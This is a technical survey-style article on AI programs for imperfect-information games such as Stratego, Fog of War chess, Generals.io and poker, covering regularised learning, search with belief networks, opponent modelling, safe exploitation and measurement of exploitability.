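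Matching pennies shows how α and η interact. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If the reference strategy also shows heads half the time and both players update together, each update multiplies a small distance from equilibrium by

√(1 + η²) / (1 + αη).

| Strength of regularisation (α) | Step size (η) | Change in distance from equilibrium per update |
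|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Grows by 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Shrinks by 0.5% |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | Grows by 0.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | Shrinks by 0.08% |

Without regularisation, the players spiral away from equilibrium at any step size. With weak regularisation of strength α, they settle only if the step size is less than about 2α.

The drawback of strong regularisation is that it usually moves the point where the strategies settle. Kubicek and colleagues use a version of matching pennies in which the first player wins one point if both coins show heads, two if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, both players show heads two thirds of the time. With the same reference strategy, the first player would settle at 48% heads when α = 1 and 64% when α = 0.1.

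A program can remove this bias by moving the reference strategy or by gradually weakening the penalty. Perolat and colleagues proved that the first approach can reach an exact equilibrium. The theory behind the second is less settled. *NashDreamer* (2026) says that no proof is known that magnetic mirror descent converges when the penalty shrinks. Kubicek and colleagues, however, describe convergence as established for regularised methods of this general kind.

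### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in 2022, was the first program to play Stratego at an expert level. It used R-NaD, an algorithm that has a moving reference strategy and was later used to train the Liar's Poker program Solly. R-NaD puts the penalty into the game's score. A player loses points for choosing an action more often than the reference strategy does, and the opponent gains the same number, so the game remains zero-sum. DeepNash did not search during play.

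It learned to bluff. In one recorded game, it used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a strong enemy piece as if the Scout were its highest-ranked piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with its Spy, which can capture the highest-ranked piece but loses to almost everything else, and lost the Spy.

DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on the Gravon website, which put it among the site's top three players of all time. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give reasons to doubt that these games were a strong test. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it.

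Sokota and colleagues may not be neutral critics of DeepNash, since they built the rival program Ataraxos, but later results support their criticism. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The two programs have never played each other. DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that DeepNash's code no longer works.

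### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos has one neural network for arranging its pieces and another for moving them. The setup network fills the squares one at a time, and the move network then plays from that position. Both networks learn from the game's result. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned setups with random ones, the program became much weaker, partly because the move network learned to expect arrangements that no sensible opponent would use.

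Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and both shrink over time. As in the matching pennies example, weaker regularisation requires smaller steps. Training also gives the setup network a bonus for varied arrangements and penalises the move network for departing from a reference strategy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random.

Sokota and colleagues compare the randomness remaining in the program's play to a reserve of energy. The program's play stayed underdeveloped if regularisation fell too slowly. If regularisation fell too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

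The program also learns only from moves that seem to have made a large difference to the result. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast, and the program learned more from each game.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |

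DeepNash's cost is a rough estimate, based partly on one developer's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos's low cost also depends on a simulator that can process millions of moves per second, which would be hard to build for most situations outside games.

### Guessing the hidden pieces

After training the setup and move networks, Sokota and colleagues trained a third, the belief network, on games that Ataraxos had played against itself. Every piece's identity is known in these games, so the network can learn to predict hidden pieces from what a player has seen. It predicts the opponent's pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account. This lets Ataraxos draw plausible arrangements without listing every possible one.

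Ataraxos uses these guesses to search before each move:

1. The belief network generates a sample of possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. For each move it is considering, Ataraxos simulates up to 40 further moves from these arrangements, with the move network playing both sides.
3. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
4. It treats these averages as if they came from training and makes one more update with magnetic mirror descent, for the current decision only. It then picks a move at random using the updated probabilities.

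With the settings Ataraxos used in its main match, if two moves are otherwise equal but one has an estimated value 0.02 higher, the formula makes that move about two and a half times as likely as the other. Search took about 1.26 seconds per move on one graphics processor.

Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of search in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 123-point lead means an expected score of about 67%. Elo is only a rough guide in Stratego, because random play narrows the gaps between players.

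| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with guesses that assume random play | 2,148 |
| Search with no penalty for departing from the move network | 1,733 |

Search without the penalty was much worse than no search. It found moves that worked against the move network's particular way of playing but failed against other opponents. The benefit of the learned guesses is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the two kinds of guesses overlap slightly.

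### Whose pieces does the network guess?

Poker programs also infer hidden cards from a player's actions, as DeepStack does when it tracks its own range. The belief network infers the opponent's pieces from their moves, but it treats the opponent as if they played like Ataraxos. In effect, it estimates what each piece would be if Ataraxos had made the same moves. It uses the opponent's moves in the current game but no information about their earlier games or habits, so it isn't a model of a particular opponent.

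The guesses could therefore be wrong about an opponent who arranges or moves pieces differently. To reduce this risk, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a standard way to help a network perform better on unfamiliar cases. Restricting search to one small update also limits how much a wrong guess can worsen play.

That limit also restricts how much search can help. Kubicek and colleagues tested methods that keep training during play instead of stopping after one update. In the larger test games, all of these methods did better than the single update, although the tests used networks trained by R-NaD, not Ataraxos itself. In a simpler test, they started from a nearly perfect strategy and assumed the opponent was playing it too. When they let the reference strategy change during the extra training, the program drifted towards a best response to that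 assumed opponent and became exploitable. Keeping the reference fixed prevented most of the drift.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships, a joint record, and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

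Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and one of DeepNash's developers, considered this a large handicap for the program. If the games were independent and the players equally good, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be about 0.00026. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer was learning as he played, but the margin leaves little doubt about who was stronger. Twenty games are too few, though, to show that nobody could find a way to beat Ataraxos.

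At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos also played 40 demonstration games against people attending the event, winning 38 and losing 2.

Players found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify by their moves. It used some common bluffs less often than people, but tried others that people consider too risky. It put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and sometimes hid its Flag in a back corner, which people find hard to defend. It seemed strangely lucky to its opponents, as if it always had the right piece in the right place.

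### From Stratego to other games

Sokota and colleagues used the same approach in three other games. One was Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces per side and calls for more bluffing and risk-taking. They first tested the program without search, because the belief network was still training. In series of 50 games, it beat the players ranked third and fourth in the world by 36 wins to 12 and 29 to 17. It also beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by 26 to 21, which is too close to show that it was better. With search it beat him by 31 to 14, although by then he had played 50 games against a very similar program.

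In Hanabi, the players work together to play cards in the right order, and each can see everyone's cards but their own. Teams of Ataraxos copies averaged 24.65 out of 25 with two players and 24.41 with five, both new records. Assuming that the other players play like Ataraxos is much safer here than in Stratego, because every teammate in these tests was a copy of it. The scores don't show how well Ataraxos would cooperate with people.

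Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Ataraxos beat the strongest earlier dou dizhu programs, PerfectDou and DouZero, over 10,000 deals against each, with the programs swapping roles. Sokota and colleagues don't report any games against people.

### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. A player usually has at most about a million possible positions to consider, few enough for a computer to store. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, a program that keeps the full list of these positions.

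The difficulty comes from what the players know about each other's knowledge. To search safely, poker programs consider every position that the players can't jointly rule out. This includes positions one player knows are false, if the other might not know that they know, and so on. Heads-up hold'em has at most about 1.6 million such combinations of cards, while Fog of War chess can have 10¹⁸ such positions. Zhang and Sandholm show two chess positions that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think".

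Obscuro stops this chain early. It discards a position if it can deduce that the opponent can deduce that it has ruled the position out. The discarded positions could still matter, so the method has no general guarantee of safety, but it preserves enough of the opponent's uncertainty for the program to bluff.

On each turn, Obscuro picks a few hundred positions at random from its list and solves the game from there with a version of CFR, gradually looking further ahead. Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, estimates the value of the positions at the edge of the search as though both players could see the whole board. Unlike Ataraxos, Obscuro has no network for judging which positions are more likely. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of the opponent's behaviour could improve its sampling.

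Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4 over two days, a result that would be unlikely between equal players (p = 0.012). It ran on an ordinary computer. Against the best earlier program, it scored 85% over 1,000 games.

Randomising less made Obscuro stronger. It randomises among at most three moves, and only when it estimates that doing so is safe. In a 1,000-game match, it scored 70% against a version without these restrictions. A player needs some randomness to stay unpredictable, but a program with a few seconds to think can only roughly estimate the right mixture of moves.

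### Generals.io with almost no special machinery

Ataraxos and Obscuro reason explicitly about hidden positions during play. A program for the online strategy game Generals.io does not, and it uses no other kind of search either. In this game, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. They can see only their own territory and the squares next to it, but a public scoreboard shows the size of each player's army and territory.

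In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a single network with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It played only against its current self, learned only from wins and losses, and was trained without human games. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The first games placed the two generals close together to help the network get started.

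In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found that methods designed specifically for hidden information, including R-NaD, did no better than well-tuned general ones like PPO. They tested the methods in 7,000 training runs on five games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Many researchers had thought that simple methods like PPO could not work in games with hidden information, but Rudolph and colleagues argue that earlier tests had used poor settings, often with too little reward for randomness.

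PPO does use some regularisation, however. Like magnetic mirror descent, it limits the size of each update, and Straka and colleagues added a bonus for randomness. They also used a running average of the network's internal settings over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which is much easier than averaging its strategies. After the early stages of training, this made the program about 65 Elo points stronger on average.

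The program came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on the game's public website. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first score is overwhelming evidence that the program was the better player, but the second is only moderately strong evidence (p = 0.03). Generals.io runs at two turns per second, so some of the program's advantage may come from acting quickly and consistently, not from better reasoning about what it can't see.

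There is some evidence that the network learned to estimate where the enemy general was. Straka and colleagues looked at one part of the network that assigns a weight to each area of the map. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, it gave the most weight to the correct area 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. They did not test whether the program's moves depended on this part.

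## How does a program model an opponent and exploit its mistakes?

Most of the strongest programs, including Pluribus and Ataraxos, play the same way against everyone. Some of the earliest poker programs instead kept records of each opponent and tried to profit from that opponent's habits.

### Guessing cards from habits

In the late 1990s, a group at the University of Alberta built Loki, a program that played limit hold'em at tables of up to ten players. They doubted that equilibrium play would be enough. *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) argued that a player whose hand is probably second best should fold against a cautious opponent but stay in against one who bluffs too much. A strategy that plays the hand the same way against both opponents wins less.

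Suppose Loki holds the ace of diamonds and the queen of clubs, and the flop is the three of hearts, four of clubs and jack of hearts. An opponent could hold any of 1,081 pairs of cards. Loki's hand beats 628 of them, ties with 9 and loses to 444, so it has a 58.5% chance of being ahead of a random hand, counting ties as half. But people don't bet with random hands, so Loki gave each of the 1,081 pairs a weight, and the weights together estimated the opponent's range.

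The starting weights depended on how often the opponent had folded, called and raised before the flop in earlier hands. After the flop, Loki used the opponent's record to estimate how strong a hand that opponent needed in order to bet. Say the estimate is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, give or take 0.2. When the opponent bets, Loki multiplies the weight of each possible hand by

m = (s − 0.4) / 0.4,

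where s is the strength of the hand, including its chance of improving. The multiplier can't go above 1 or below 0.01, so Loki never rules out a hand completely.

| Opponent's possible hand | Weight before the bet | Strength (s) | Multiplier (m) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace and jack of clubs | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pair of fives | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Jack of clubs and four of hearts | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
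| Queen and ten of spades | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A jack and a four make two pair, but few players would have kept them before the flop. A queen and a ten were a likely hand before the flop, but this opponent would rarely bet with them now.

In one test, a copy of Loki with opponent modelling played nine copies without it. After 100,000 hands with $2 and $4 bets, the copy with modelling was about $5,000 ahead, or 5 cents a hand, so modelling helped against simple programs that never changed. Loki also won consistently against people online, for play money, but those results were too noisy to show whether modelling had helped.

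Loki's records were crude. They distinguished situations only by the betting round and the number of bets to call, according to Papp (1998), one of the program's developers. Loki mixed the observed frequencies with default values until it had 20 observations of a situation, and it made no special use of the cards that opponents revealed at a showdown. Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2002) described its successor, Poki, in *The challenge of poker*. Poki used learning methods, including neural networks, to build its statistical models.

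### Inferring a whole strategy

A program can also try to infer an opponent's entire strategy. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012), which first appeared in 2005, describes how to do this with Bayes' rule. The program starts with a prior, a judgement of how likely each possible strategy is before play begins. After observing a set of hands O, it updates the probability of each strategy β:

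P(β | O) ∝ P(β) × Π<sub>h</sub> P(h | β).

The product runs over the observed hands. If a hand h ended in a showdown, P(h | β) depends on how likely β was to take the observed actions with the cards the opponent showed. If someone folded, the opponent's cards stayed hidden, so the program adds up the probabilities for every set of cards the opponent could have held.

Southey and colleagues tested the method in 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, with 1,000 candidate strategies drawn from the prior. One candidate usually dominated the others within 20 hands. The Bayesian programs won more than either an equilibrium strategy or Vexbot, an earlier program that relied on observed frequencies without a prior. However, the opponents came from the same prior the programs used, which is the most favourable test possible.

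Texas hold'em was harder because a program almost never sees the same information set twice, so it has to generalise from one situation to another. Southey and colleagues used a prior designed by an expert, which described each player with five numbers, such as how often the player bluffs relative to the equilibrium rate. After 200 hands, their Bayesian program was barely ahead of Vexbot.

### Why researchers turned to equilibrium

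A match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands, which is very little data for a game this large. Folding also hides the cards that would explain the opponent's actions.

Suppose a player in Kuhn poker always checks with the queen, and the opponent then bets 60% of the time. If the opponent is betting every king and a fifth of the jacks, only one bet in six is a bluff, and the player should fold. If the opponent is betting 60% of kings and 60% of jacks, half the bets are bluffs, and the player should call. A player who always folds the queen never sees the opponent's card and so can't tell these two strategies apart.

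Vexbot could get stuck this way. If its model wrongly predicted that its opponent always had a winning hand in some situation, Vexbot started folding there and never saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

Opponents also change their strategies. Loki's developers noticed that it did well in online games until some people spotted its weaknesses and adjusted. Southey and colleagues assumed that the opponent's strategy stays fixed, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic. An opponent could also mislead the program by playing one way early in a match and then switching.

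An equilibrium strategy avoids all three problems because it needs no information about the opponent. In 1998, Loki's developers quoted a recent forecast that nobody was likely to ever solve full-scale poker, and they claimed that a world-class program would need strong opponent modelling. Within a decade, CFR made it possible to compute good approximations of an equilibrium. Programs based on CFR then beat professionals without modelling them, which showed that the developers' claim was wrong.

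### The danger of a wrong model

An equilibrium strategy wins less than it could against a weak opponent. In a 2007 talk, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson divided the Alberta group's methods into "playing to not lose", "playing to win" and "playing to win, carefully". CFR belonged to the first group and best responses to the second.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how badly a best response to one opponent can do against others. They built models of seven limit hold'em programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model. The best response to a very weak program called A60 won 2,170 mbb per hand from it, while an approximate equilibrium strategy won only 93. But the same best response lost 305 to 701 mbb per hand against every other program in the test. The best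 responses to the other six programs all lost even to A60.

Small errors in the model matter too. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long they had trained. Against S1239, its own best response won 106 mbb per hand, but the best response to S1399 won only 75.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy, the restricted Nash response, is to treat the model as only partly right. They solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything:

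σ₂ = p σ<sub>model</sub> + (1 − p) σ<sub>free</sub>.

In the modified game, a hidden coin flip at the start of each hand decides whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability p, or can play freely. When free, the opponent does as much damage as it can, so the program's equilibrium strategy has to profit from the model while guarding against everything else. If p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. CFR can solve the modified game because the coin flip is built into it.

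Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors models its opponent as always picking rock, and p is 1/2. The restricted Nash response is to pick paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It never picks scissors, which lose to rock, but it sometimes picks rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. The table compares this strategy with a simpler compromise, which flips a coin each round to decide whether to pick paper or play the equilibrium strategy.

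| Strategy | Average gain against always rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Simple mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Restricted Nash response | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The restricted response wins more than the mixture and is less exploitable. The restricted response is the same for any p between 1/3 and 2/3. Below that range, the free part of the opponent's strategy can completely balance out the extra rocks, so the program plays the equilibrium. Above that range, the program always picks paper.

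Johanson and colleagues proved a general version of this advantage. No strategy that is equally or less exploitable can earn more against the model than the restricted Nash response. In limit hold'em, they chose p for each opponent so that the response would be exploitable by about 100 mbb per hand in their simplified game. The table gives winnings in mbb per hand for four of the seven targets. "Others" is the average against the seven programs that the response was not designed to beat.

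| Target | Equilibrium program against target | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted response: target | Restricted response: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |

The restricted responses gave up much of the profit against the weakest programs but avoided heavy losses elsewhere. They still did worse against other programs than the equilibrium program, which averaged between 51 and 59 against the same sets, so a restricted response is the better choice only if the opponent is likely enough to resemble the model.

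A program that doesn't know its opponent can prepare several strategies and choose among them as it plays. Polaris, which the Alberta group entered in matches against professionals in 2007 and 2008, worked this way. One strategy from the 2007 match, Orange, came from solving a version of poker in which the winner of each hand receives 7% extra. The bonus made Orange overly aggressive in the ordinary game, though still close to equilibrium.

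Johanson and colleagues tested the idea with four prepared counter-strategies and a rule that favoured whichever had won the most so far, while still trying the others. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs that none of the four was designed to beat, the team of restricted responses won more than the equilibrium program did, but a team of best responses did poorly.

*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) later combined restricted responses with Monte Carlo CFR. The combined method learned faster in small games and also worked in limit hold'em.

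### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

Using a single value of p means trusting every part of the model equally. In practice, a program sees an opponent's first decisions in every hand but never sees some later ones. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that restricted Nash responses failed for this reason when data was scarce. In the models, the opponent always called in situations the program had never seen. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent.

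Their alternative, the data-biased response, uses a separate probability for each information set. One version is

p(I) = p<sub>max</sub> × n / (1 + n),

where n is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act at information set I. With no observations, p(I) is 0 and the program prepares for the worst. After one observation it is half of p<sub>max</sub>, and after nine it is 90%.

Johanson and Bowling tested the approach against a program similar to Orange. Another version, in which confidence rises steadily over the first ten observations, did better than the equilibrium strategy with any amount of data, though only very slightly with 100 or 1,000 hands. It also worked with data from the opponent playing against itself, although such data was useless for building a restricted Nash response.

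These tests solved only part of the data problem. Every observation included both players' cards, even after a fold, when a real opponent wouldn't reveal theirs. The opponent's strategy also stayed fixed.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted and data-biased responses carry some risk from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm found a way for a program to exploit opponents while always expecting to win at least the value of the game. According to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their own conjecture in 2015.

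The method keeps a running total of "gifts", which are mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy. The program may play a best response to its model only if the response's exploitability is no greater than the total. Otherwise, it plays the equilibrium. After each hand, the total k changes:

k<sub>new</sub> = k + u(σ, τ) − v.

Here v is the value of the game and σ is the strategy the program just used. The strategy τ is the opponent's best reply to σ among the strategies that take the observed actions with the cards the opponent held. The program therefore assumes that the opponent made no mistakes beyond those observed.

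In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player checks with the jack, the second player bets with the king, and the first player calls. Calling loses two units, while folding would have lost one. The players are dealt these cards in one deal out of six, so the mistake costs the first player an average of 1/6 of a unit per hand. The program adds 1/6 to its total rather than the whole extra unit it won, because it won that unit partly by being dealt the king. After three such mistakes, the total is large enough for the program to play one hand with a strategy that is exploitable by half a unit.

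Errors in frequency alone are not gifts, so in rock-paper-scissors the program could never start exploiting an opponent who always picks rock.

The method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which is not available in large forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini adapted it to start from an approximate one. Their version guarantees that the program will do at least as well, on average, as its original strategy would against the toughest opponent.

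### Checking each counter-strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published a method in July 2026 that measures the risk of each counter-strategy directly. The user sets a budget, which is the most that the program's strategy may lose per hand, on average, to a perfect opponent. In their main tests in Leduc hold'em, the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it six times during an 800-hand match:

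1. It groups similar situations into 12 pools and counts the opponent's actions in each. When the opponent's card is hidden, it divides the observation among the cards the opponent could have held.
2. It looks for actions that the opponent takes much more or less often than at equilibrium. A difference counts only if the program can be statistically confident that it exceeds 10 percentage points.
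3. It builds a model of the opponent from these differences, using the smallest deviation that fits the evidence.
4. It computes a restricted response to the model, using a form of data-biased response with the same p everywhere.
5. It calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent would win from this response. If the amount is within the budget, the program can play the response and try a higher p. If not, it tries a lower p.

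The last step does not use the model, so a wrong model can't push the expected loss over the budget, though it can make the program miss a profit or choose an unprofitable response.

Restricted responses can earn a lot relative to their risk, even before this check. Against one opponent who called far too often, the response at p = 0.5 earned 46% of a best response's winnings with 6% of its exploitability. This calculation assumed a perfect model of the opponent, and restricted responses earned much less against other opponents for the same risk.

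In the main test, the program had to learn about 24 opponents as it played. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy the program used. Both are in chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule | 0.034 | Not calculated |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
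| Certified responses | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The cautious rule tests a suspected weakness in about one hand in ten and switches to a full best response only after these trials have proved profitable. The certified program gained 6.2 times as much as the cautious rule. The simple mixture, which plays a best response to the model half the time and the equilibrium otherwise, gained slightly more than the certified program, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the budget.

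The fixed restricted response did nearly as well as the certified program and also happened to stay within the budget, so most of the improvement over the cautious rule comes from using restricted responses. The check adds a guarantee, which matters most against opponents who adapt. Li and Huang tested an opponent that pretended to be weak, then switched to a best response once the program tried to exploit it. The certified program lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while a version without a budget lost 1.25.

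The guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because the budget applies to each hand separately. Over 800 hands, a program with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand could lose up to 120 chips on average to a perfect opponent. In return, it can exploit an opponent who takes an action too often or too rarely, even when those errors never count as gifts.

A shortage of data remains a problem. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires around 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match supplies only 40 to 155 per pool. Against 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread across many situations, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

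The method also works only in games small enough for a program to calculate an exact best response. The largest game Li and Huang tried has 780 information sets.

Larger games require search, but earlier programs that combined search with opponent models assumed perfect play beyond the point where the search stopped, so they couldn't plan to profit from later mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) uses the opponent model beyond that point too. There, the program chooses among several ways to continue, as Pluribus does, while the opponent plays according to the model. This more than doubled winnings against opponents who made late mistakes in poker and Battleship. However, the program received the opponent model in advance rather than learning it during play.

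### Learning to exploit from past hands

A neural network can learn to recognise an opponent's style and respond to it. Murgoci and colleagues' AlphaExploitem builds on AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program that learned by playing against its own past versions. AlphaHoldem plays each hand without using earlier ones, but AlphaExploitem adds a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to process the complete record of previous hands against the same opponent.

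The transformer has two levels. One summarises each past hand, including every action and every card revealed, and the other combines the summaries into a description of the session so far. Other parts of the network handle the current hand. AlphaExploitem learns what to look for, whereas earlier programs of this kind usually relied on statistics that their developers had chosen, such as how often an opponent raises.

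AlphaExploitem trains with PPO against three groups of opponents: strong past versions of itself, a wider range of past versions, and simple programs with obvious flaws. In Leduc hold'em, the flawed programs include a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time, a "calling station" that always calls, and a "folder" that folds 95% of the time when it can. Murgoci and colleagues then tested AlphaExploitem against these programs and others it had never played. The table shows its winnings in big blinds per hand.

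| Game and opponents | With past hands | With past hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, familiar | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Leduc hold'em, familiar | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc hold'em, new | 1.16 | 0.52 |

Hiding the past hands could hurt a network that learned to rely on them, so this comparison might exaggerate how much the program gained from adapting. But an AlphaHoldem-style program that had never used past hands also won only about 0.5 big blinds per hand against the familiar Leduc opponents, which suggests that most of the gain came from adapting. The adaptive program's similar results against new Leduc opponents suggest that it learned to recognise general styles instead of memorising particular opponents. But some of the new opponents were close variants of the old ones, such as a maniac that raises 75% of the time.

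The method doesn't limit how much AlphaExploitem could lose to an opponent who exploits it. In Leduc, it came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, but this is weak evidence of safety, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't win more from a player who makes the right kinds of plays too often or too rarely.

Murgoci and colleagues assume that flawed opponents do not adapt. The past versions used in training can respond to earlier hands, but almost all the test opponents follow a fixed strategy. The exception, in Kuhn poker, switches between a maniac and a folder every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem does. The tests therefore don't show what would happen against someone who notices the exploitation and sets a trap, as Li and Huang's deceptive opponent did.

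### Letting a person supply the model

In commercial poker software, the user can supply the opponent model, so the program doesn't have to learn one. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes nodelocking, a feature that the training tool GTO Wizard added in July 2026 for Omaha, a relative of Texas hold'em. A user who thinks an opponent reraises too rarely can lower the reraising frequency at one decision. The software finds the least exploitable way for the opponent to play at that frequency, then computes the best reply, which in this case is to enter the pot with many more hands. Users can also practise against eight ready-made opponent profiles, including maniacs and calling stations.

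## Can the strongest programs themselves be exploited?

The three best no-limit programs in the 2016 computer poker competition were almost equally strong, and every match between them ended with a margin below 24 mbb per hand. These results did not measure how much each program would lose to an opponent who knew its strategy, and calculating an exact best response to find out is not feasible in full no-limit hold'em.

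*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a way to estimate, with little computation, how much a program would lose to its worst-case opponent. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs from 2016 and two older ones from the University of Alberta. Each would lose more than 3,180 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, over four times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

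### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, plays ordinary hands against a program while having full access to that program's strategy. It works as follows:

1. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the program takes that action with it. This gives the program's exact range.
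2. For each bet it could make, it works out how often the program would fold and how its own cards would do against the remaining hands.
3. It takes the most profitable action, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

If there is no bet to call, the value of betting B into a pot of P is

fP + (1 − f)[w(P + B) − (1 − w)B],

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the chance of winning if it calls. Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, the program folds 60% of the time, and local best response wins 20% of the time when called. The bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (40 − 80) = 44 chips. If checking to the end would win 30% of the time, it is worth only 30 chips, so local best response bets.

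Local best response is crude because it looks only one action ahead. But it plays legal poker, so on average it wins no more than a true best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on a program's exploitability. The table shows these winnings in mbb per hand when local best response only checked or called in the first two betting rounds.

| Program | With pot-sized and all-in bets | With 56 bet sizes |
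|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program without card abstraction | −536 | 2,403 |

Local best response won more from Slumbot when it waited until the third round to bet. When it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start, it bet too much too early and won only 763 mbb per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more than Act1 in this test.

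Schmid blames the losses on the way programs round unexpected bets to sizes they have prepared for. Lisý and Bowling's results point more to card abstraction, the grouping of similar hands. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb per hand even when local best response used only bet sizes the program had prepared for, so rounding can't explain that loss. It does explain why the program without card abstraction lost so much to unfamiliar bet sizes, since that program had prepared for very few.

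Results against that last program also show that the test can miss a weakness. When limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, local best response lost 536 mbb per hand to the program, while an exact best response with the same options would have won 90 mbb per hand.

Local best response later lost to both DeepStack and ReBeL in their developers' experiments. This is a clear improvement on the 2016 programs, but it doesn't prove that either is close to unexploitable.

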